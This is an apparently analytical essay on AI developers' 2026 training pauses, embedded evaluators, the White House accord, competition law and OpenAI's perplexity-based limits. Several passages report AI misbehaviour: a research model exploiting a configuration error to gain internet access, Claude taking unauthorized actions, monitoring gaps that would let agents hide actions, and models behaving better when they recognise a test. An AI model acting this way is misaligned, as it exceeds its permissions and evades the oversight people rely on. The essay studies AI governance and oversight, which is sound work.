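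Much of OpenAI's work continued. Liu (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that Altman still expected to release new models soon and that he said the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Other experiments took up most of the chips that the restrictions on Astra had freed.

No outsider seems to have confirmed the pause at the time. Liu describes online commenters who wondered whether laboratories would start citing safety when a training run went badly. The question was reasonable, because outsiders see no new model whether a run has failed or a laboratory has paused out of caution. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but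 according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

The second pause began in late September, when OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, but OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October. A rival that had slowed down in response to the announced pause could have kept waiting for 22 days after OpenAI resumed. It is unclear whether the resumed training included the large run that had been on hold since August.

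OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify them. It slowed down while trailing Anthropic in revenue. Liu reports that OpenAI's revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. But Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

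### What Anthropic was doing at the same time

Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Heath (2026) suggested three possible explanations for the difference between the companies in *Will Anthropic slow down*: Anthropic's alignment work might be ahead of OpenAI's, its internal models might be less capable, or it might be seeing warning signs that it had not discussed.

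The last guess was the closest. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in late July, as Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune. It had stopped using the riskier environments for reinforcement learning and paused outside cybersecurity tests of models before release. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some high-risk environments still needed manual review or better monitoring. Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

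The dates suggest that the two companies' pauses overlapped. If so, the leading American developers were both holding back some training in August, although the public information available to OpenAI suggested that Anthropic was not. Anthropic's pause began before OpenAI's announcement, so it can't have been a response to it, but the announcement may have encouraged Anthropic to disclose the pause.

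### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if dissatisfied with its progress. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the decision.

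Anthropic also began an experiment in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Older models can presumably keep helping with that research during the wait. Separately, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its safeguards against misuse were not yet good enough for them. It moved more than 100 specialists to safety and security work, but smaller research projects continued.

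Outsiders can easily check the pause on general releases, because a release is public. Checking the pretraining delay requires access to Anthropic. The embedded evaluators now working there could probably confirm that a large run has not started. They would have more trouble establishing that the run would otherwise have started in November, since big training runs often slip for ordinary reasons. The 14-day wait is the hardest to check, because someone would have to monitor how staff used the new model, and because Anthropic decides which models count as advancing the frontier.

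Amodei argues that six weeks is "substantial" because American developers usually stay within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week standstill would use up about half of its lead. If he is right, Anthropic probably lacks the clear lead that would have obliged it to delay under its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it seems to have done more than its conditional promise required.

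Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, 11 days after the company went public, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news could have caused the rise, so it is weak evidence of what a longer delay would cost the company. Still, Heath had expected a strong market reaction if OpenAI had made its August announcement as a listed company, and a fall in Anthropic's shares would have discouraged other companies from following its example.

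OpenAI replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they also proposed shared safety standards. No rival seems to have announced a matching delay by 5 December, though five days is a short time to decide on one.

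### How much time Anthropic's delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The figure comes from the group's model of AI progress, which the group thinks slightly underestimates the delay (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The estimate is much shorter than six weeks mainly because it assumes that Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can still look for better algorithms, run smaller experiments and improve existing models, and the postponed run can use whatever they discover. By the group's numbers, each day of pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by one to two hours. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks but by less than 2% in three days.

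In the same model, the waiting period delays progress more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout a takeoff, the period when AI rapidly improves AI, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Each wait lasts only two weeks, but it applies to every new frontier model, so the delays can add up. This estimate is more speculative than the one for pretraining because Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

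For the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants legislators to require, the group's median estimates are about two months and 3.5 to five months. These assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The group also warns that both numbers are highly uncertain.

Lifland is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's decision, because Lifland's group wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. But the group does not dismiss everything Anthropic does, and it calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible".

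A better criticism of the two-to-three-day figure is that it measures only when dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic delayed the run to have better safeguards when it starts. If six weeks of work stopped someone from stealing the new model, the delay would be valuable even if the model's capabilities arrived on the same date. But a delay at one company postpones the first dangerous model only until a rival builds one. If Anthropic would have built such a model one day before OpenAI, a three-day delay at Anthropic postpones the first dangerous model by only one day.

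### Whether these slowdowns needed mutual visibility

One reading of the two cases is that developers can slow down without seeing each other's progress, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. A company whose models break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, resignations and angry officials whatever its competitors do, so it may gain from fixing the problem even if it falls somewhat behind.

The assurance game can include this private benefit. In the original game, a developer that slowed got 4 if its rival slowed and 0 if its rival raced, while a developer that raced got 3 or 2 in the same two cases. If better security is worth an extra 3 to a developer that slows, it gets 7 or 3 instead. Slowing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so the developer does not need to watch its rival.

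A developer that slows for longer loses more ground to its rival. If slowing alone would be worth −2 without the security benefit, it is worth 1 with it, which is less than the 2 from racing. The developer should then slow only if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that its rival will too. If slowing alone would be worth −6 without the benefit, the chance has to be at least 56%. Seeing a rival's progress therefore matters little for a pause of a few weeks to repair one's own security, but it can affect whether a developer accepts a pause of many months.

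This supports a second reading, that the slowdowns were small because the companies couldn't rely on each other. Amodei judged the size of the delay by how closely rivals were following. According to Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026), Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other laboratories. Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" when it disclosed its summer pauses.

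What happened in August is probably the best evidence for this reading. If each company had known that the other was holding back training, both could have taken longer over their repairs without either losing ground to the other. They would still have had to worry about Google DeepMind and Chinese developers.

But better visibility would not necessarily have made the slowdowns much longer. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because of AI's benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Even perfect knowledge of OpenAI's laboratory would not change those views. Pauses may also be short because, as former OpenAI director Helen Toner argues, pacing means taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, which may sometimes be only a few weeks. It is hard to know when that time has passed. Freedman expects the length of slowdowns to depend on market pressure and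 on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally, and seeing a rival's progress would not make alignment easier to verify.

### Setting an example

In Amodei's theory of a "Race to the Top", one company's restraint can spread without an agreement. A developer adopts a responsible practice and publicises it, and competition pushes others to copy it. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes exert similar pressure.

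This requires only one-way disclosure. Rivals and potential recruits need to know what Anthropic does, but Anthropic doesn't need to know how close its rivals are to AGI. There is also no trigger to argue about, because Anthropic acts first and asks for nothing in return. But the disclosure has to be believable. A recruit who cares about the 14-day wait has little reason to choose Anthropic over a rival if nobody can tell whether Anthropic's staff observe the wait.

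The theory works better for safeguards than for delays. A company that copies Anthropic's monitoring can keep developing new models, but one that copies a six-week delay loses time. The waiting period falls in between, since it is short and a rival could adopt it as a routine. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. This delay does not seem to have led competitors to delay their own models.

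Amodei says the race to the top works best when Anthropic is the leading company. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safeguards. If even the best safeguards are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the improvement does not make up for the added racing. Amodei accepts that a company can still set an example from second place, though less powerfully. If Anthropic would lose only a little influence by falling behind, it could reasonably wait much longer than six weeks.

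Participants in a LessWrong discussion, *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, considered a much larger step, a full pause by Anthropic. One argued that the pause would be irreversible, that the company could do it only once, and that it had very little chance of setting off a global pause. Another agreed that the outcome was uncertain but asked what the alternative was. This participant found it implausible that Anthropic would solve alignment in time while any company that overtook it could not.

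## Anthropic's plan for evaluators inside every company

Amodei does not want Anthropic to pause alone. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed three steps to slow capability improvements across the whole industry without halting development. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to its staff, systems and training processes. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

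Amodei writes that the steps need not happen strictly in this order, but there is good reason to start with the evaluators. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to slow down before evaluators were in place, each would have to take the other's word for it, and new inspectors might need months to learn how the companies work. Evaluators who already knew both companies could start checking at once. Anthropic could also admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and it committed to doing so in the essay.

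Admitting evaluators doesn't by itself slow AI development, so it won't convince everyone that Anthropic is serious. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that Anthropic's June essay was not a genuine call to slow down and that Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Although evaluators can't determine what Amodei wants, they could check whether Anthropic keeps a promise, which is more useful to a rival.

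### What an evaluator could see from inside

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model that only the company's staff were using might also tamper with its successor. Testing a finished model reveals little about risks that depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where its agents run. Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

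To check a slowdown, an evaluator with access to a company's schedules, computing records and internal messages could see whether a training run had started, how many chips the company had moved to other research, and whether staff were using a new model before a waiting period ended.

Judging whether a company has made its models safe is much harder. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could prove false. This is a serious problem for Amodei's version of pacing, in which companies take "adequate time" to make their models safe and evaluators confirm it. Evaluators can confirm that Anthropic waited 14 days, but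 they can't yet determine whether that was long enough.

### METR's work at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face about a similar role. It wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

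Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove sensitive information. METR may therefore publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes, but perhaps without the evidence for it. METR may disclose that Anthropic had information removed and whether a finding depended significantly on it.

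The best trial so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, which began two months before the October announcement. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. It adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

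METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it believed. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up in research at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement wasn't false, but a competitor reading it would have been more confident than Anthropic was that the company was below its threshold.

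### OpenAI's pilot and the dismissal of three researchers

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic by giving evaluators employee-level access. Two months later, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but praises the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to admit them.

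| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably test its monitoring again | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Check whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
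| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models to help monitor and correct training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

These assessments concern alignment and safeguards. None of the four organisations is responsible for reporting how fast OpenAI's research is moving or whether the company is keeping a promise to slow down. Goodfire's position is also a little awkward, because OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined.

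OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal.

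Conversations with employees are valuable because employees know which records to ask for, but a dispute at OpenAI may have made them more cautious. On 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that an OpenAI investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

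The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. An employee whose job includes talking to evaluators can still disclose something without permission, and OpenAI has good reason to control information that a thief or a competitor could use. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI punished the kind of conversation that embedded evaluation depends on. Even if it isn't, employees who are unsure what they may tell evaluators will probably tell them less. Written rules would help, and so would letting evaluators hear sensitive information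 in confidence.

### How far the comparison with bank supervisors holds

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Both see how an institution behaves between formal reports and can ask follow-up questions. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks the necessary independence, staff and authority.

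The most convincing objection is that METR lacks the authority of a bank regulator. American law entitles bank examiners to see a bank's records, and their agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice or remove its executives. METR has only the access that Anthropic chooses to give it, and Anthropic can end that access. If METR found that the company had broken a promise to delay, it could publish that conclusion but could not stop the training run.

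On independence, Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks such ties might require METR to withdraw under the standards of financial auditing. But METR relies on donations rather than fees, and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. It also said publicly that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence and had plausibly crossed its own warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would not have said this, though METR might hesitate to publish something that could end its access.

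Legal power doesn't guarantee good supervision either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Even well-run bank supervision has another limitation as a model for a conditional slowdown. Examiners' findings are confidential, so one bank doesn't normally learn what they found at another. The Federal Reserve's stress tests come closer to what AI developers would need, because the Fed applies the same hypothetical recession to every large bank and publishes the results for each, so anyone can compare them.

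### How a finding could reach a competitor

Suppose METR's team at Anthropic sees that a large training run has stopped. OpenAI would not learn of it from METR, even though METR also works there. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved may know about a developer's unreleased models, and that they refer to those models by codename. Companies would be foolish to admit METR without such rules, but the rules also mean that neither company learns anything about the other from METR's work at both.

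| Who receives the finding | What they could learn | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The public, including rivals | The evaluator's conclusions and some of the evidence | Redactions and the time it takes to publish |
| A government | Confidential details as well as conclusions | Officials may have no duty to act or to tell rivals |
| Rivals alone | An answer to an agreed question, such as whether a run has stopped | The inspected company's consent and competition law |

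According to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, METR suggested a similar approach to information about risk, in which companies could share sensitive material with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries instead of the public. METR also warned that disclosure might discourage developers from looking for risks. For example, a developer that had to report crossing a threshold might stop measuring how close it was.

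Redactions can make even a good evaluator useless to a rival. In the original assurance game, an auditor's favourable report was worth acting on only if no more than 45% of racing rivals could pass as slowing. An evaluator that notices 80% of broken promises misses only 20%, well within that limit. But if redactions hide 40% of its discoveries, rivals hear about only 48% of broken promises. The other 52% go unreported, which is over the limit.

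Letting an evaluator reveal that a company has redacted something important partly solves this problem, because rivals can treat the notice as a warning. But many of these warnings would be false alarms. Anthropic's redactions were extensive, for example, and nobody has suggested that they hid a broken promise. Agreeing in advance on one or two facts that no company may redact would work better.

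The findings also have to be comparable. Suppose company A used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20, while company B, measured on the same scale, used to gain 16 and now gains 24. If evaluators report only the acceleration, they will report 2 times for A and 1.5 times for B, and readers could wrongly conclude that A is improving faster than B.

METR's Anthropic figures have a similar problem. On an index of benchmark results, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. A competitor would need to know which explanation was right before comparing Anthropic's pace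 with its own.

METR has already done something closer to a bank stress test. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the risks from AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, then wrote a private report for each company and a public report on all four. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but they had no editorial control. In a similar exercise, METR could ask each company, on the same date, the same few questions about the pace of its research. It would need permission to publish every answer, including any that were embarrassing.

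### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Under the two-page accord, a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

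- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts

These four layers could help a company notice its own problems. But the external auditor reports to the board of the company it audits, and none of the layers requires the company to slow down or requires anyone to tell competitors how fast it is advancing. The companies did agree to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they could use those meetings to design reports that outsiders could compare.

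The accord is also easier to satisfy than Amodei's proposal. A company could meet it by hiring an auditor for a few weeks each year to review its controls, whereas an embedded evaluator would stay and follow the work as it happened. OpenAI presents its pilot as fulfilling the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible, though OpenAI's announcement did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as also telling companies to press ahead and project optimism. The White House has considered making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

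### What competition law allows

Even companies that trusted each other's evaluators might not be free to slow down together. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

The U.S. Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to release no stronger models for six months, a court could well treat this as an agreement among competitors to limit output, which is one of the clearest violations. The companies could face criminal charges, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

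The companies would probably reply that racing is dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The engineers had banned competitive bidding because they thought price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that companies can't defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments should go to Congress.

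Carmakers are a closer comparison, because they held back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The delays in these cases allegedly harmed the public, whereas an AI slowdown would aim to protect it. European law can exempt an agreement whose benefits to consumers outweigh the loss of competition, but no court seems to have decided whether avoiding an AI disaster would count as such a benefit.

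Sharing information carries less legal risk than agreeing to slow down, but the risk depends on what the companies share. Warning a rival about a security flaw is unlikely to reduce competition much, but telling it when the next model will launch, or how much computing power the model will use, could help the companies coordinate without an explicit agreement. Sharing through an evaluator lowers the risk by keeping most commercial details private, but competitors can still break the law through an intermediary.

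A conditional promise made in public might even cause legal trouble by itself. In 2004 Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, used a call with investors to set out how it would end a price war if its rival cooperated. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A developer that offers to slow down if its rivals do is making a similar conditional offer. Officials would probably treat a safety policy more leniently than a plan to raise prices, but a cautious company lawyer might still want assurance in advance.

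A developer can still slow down by itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. Companies may also lobby the government together for rules that would slow them all.

A law could make every developer wait, which companies could obey without agreeing on anything among themselves. Congress could also exempt certain safety agreements from competition law. The Justice Department could state that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan, but this would not prevent private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act protects companies that carry out a voluntary agreement the government has approved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. But Congress wrote those provisions mainly to expand production for national defence, so they are an awkward fit for an agreement to slow down.

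### The five principles for legislation

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei set out five principles for a law on frontier AI. The first three would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two are a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a slower pace at the frontier overall. Amodei would also give the government power to block risky training. Under such a law, evaluators would not depend on a company's goodwill for access, and the government could act on their findings.

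The proposed speed limit would make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build each generation and can't start until it can use the previous one. It would produce about three generations a year without a wait and 1.7 with a 90-day wait. If AI cut the building time to 30 days, the company would produce about 12 a year without the wait but only three with it. The rule therefore has a larger effect as research speeds up. In practice, it would slow companies less than in this example, because older models could work on the next generation during the wait.

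To enforce the rule, a regulator would need to know when a company finished a model, how much stronger it was than the last one, and whether anyone had used it for research too soon. Embedded evaluators could find out all of this. The increase in strength would cause the most arguments, since a company could make a series of small improvements and claim that none produced a "much stronger" model. But competitors would not need to see each other's laboratories as long as they trusted the regulator to apply the same rule to everyone.

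David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that an established company is shaping regulation to suit itself and burden its competitors. Sacks had already objected to a White House order on AI in the spring. According to CGTN (2026), which cites Politico and other media, he phoned Trump to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China.

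Sacks has a point about the burden. A large company can more easily absorb audits and a delay of several months than a new one can, and Anthropic already has evaluators in its offices. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, but their support doesn't answer the charge, because the rules could favour all the established companies.

In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had advocated AI regulation even when this led people to accuse it of regulatory capture. The details of the November proposal are better evidence against that accusation. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for one lenient national rule and immunity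 for obeying it.

The speed limit could also hurt Anthropic more than its rivals if Anthropic is in the lead, since its models would often be the first that had to wait. The effect depends largely on whether "much stronger" means stronger than the company's own last model or stronger than anyone's. Under the first reading, a small developer catching up would also have to wait, which would help the leaders stay ahead.

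## OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds and measurements

Amodei's speed limit would apply to "much stronger" models, so somebody would have to measure how much stronger a model is. OpenAI has proposed that frontier developers track their progress with a common measure and agree on limits that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better.

### How the proposal developed

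OpenAI had suggested similar ideas before. In its 2023 essay on AGI, it suggested that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. In November 2025, it said frontier labs should agree on shared safety principles, which it compared to building codes and fire standards.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case more urgently in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Its tests suggest that this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining makes models smarter even when they write out no reasoning.

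Pachocki therefore wants policies such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework to become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Until then, Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace. The essay also explains why OpenAI might not slow down much by itself. Pachocki thinks the world needs powerful AI to defend against other AI, and OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

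Later that month, OpenAI promised to start work on voluntary standards with other labs, "with or without government support". It also said it would advocate compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* common limits based on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, together with other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. More limits would follow.

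Eight days later, Altman and Brockman described a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In the same post, OpenAI called it imperative to continue building smarter AI, so this is not a proposal to halt. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports their argument that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Developers would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability, as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) also reports.

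| Question | What OpenAI has suggested | What seems to remain open |
|---|---|---|
| What is the limit? | A level of perplexity and other measurements, or a distance above human ability | The first number and its starting date |
| Who judges? | Developers use common tests and check each other's safety claims | Who settles a dispute about whether a developer has reached the milestone |
| Who enforces it? | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies | Which of them, and with what powers |
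| What if a developer refuses? | Labs should start voluntarily | Whether the others remain bound |

Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, confirms that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. OpenAI's position on enforcement is also unsettled. The company published a plan for federal regulation in June, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* notes that the evaluator in that plan cannot block a model's deployment. A "mandated safety bar" would presumably need an enforcer with more power.

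Altman partly addressed refusal at a conference before the November proposals, where, Stanciuc recounts, he said no company should let its safety depend on what rivals do. If OpenAI applied that principle here, it would respect the limit even if xAI or a Chinese developer ignored it. But OpenAI has not promised to do so, and such a promise would be hard to keep.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining it learns to predict each token from the ones before it. To test the model, a developer checks how much probability it gives to each token in text that was not in the training data.

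Suppose the text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4, which is their geometric mean. Perplexity is 1 divided by this mean, so it is 4. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. In symbols, for N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

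perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. OpenAI's published figures are below 1 because they are logarithms of perplexity (the pretraining loss). The table converts them to perplexities, assuming natural logarithms. The figures are from Pachocki's essay, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Mean probability of the right token |
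|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | About 50% |

The ten-point rise from 37% to 47% covers the whole distance from an early chatbot to new mathematics. Pachocki admits not knowing what abilities will appear in the last range, and thinks developers may not yet be testing for them. This uncertainty is the best argument for a limit based on perplexity. A developer can only write tests for dangers it has thought of, but a general measure of progress might give it reason to be careful before it knows what the danger is.

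Perplexity is also a better basis for a limit than computing power, the measure OpenAI had in mind in 2023. If a developer finds a training method that gets three times as much from each chip, its model's perplexity will fall even if the developer uses no more chips, so a cap on chips would miss the improvement.

### What OpenAI's curve reveals about its research speed

OpenAI published scores for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

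Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores would give rivals a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Rivals now know that OpenAI's pretraining is improving quickly again after a long lull. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were almost three years apart.

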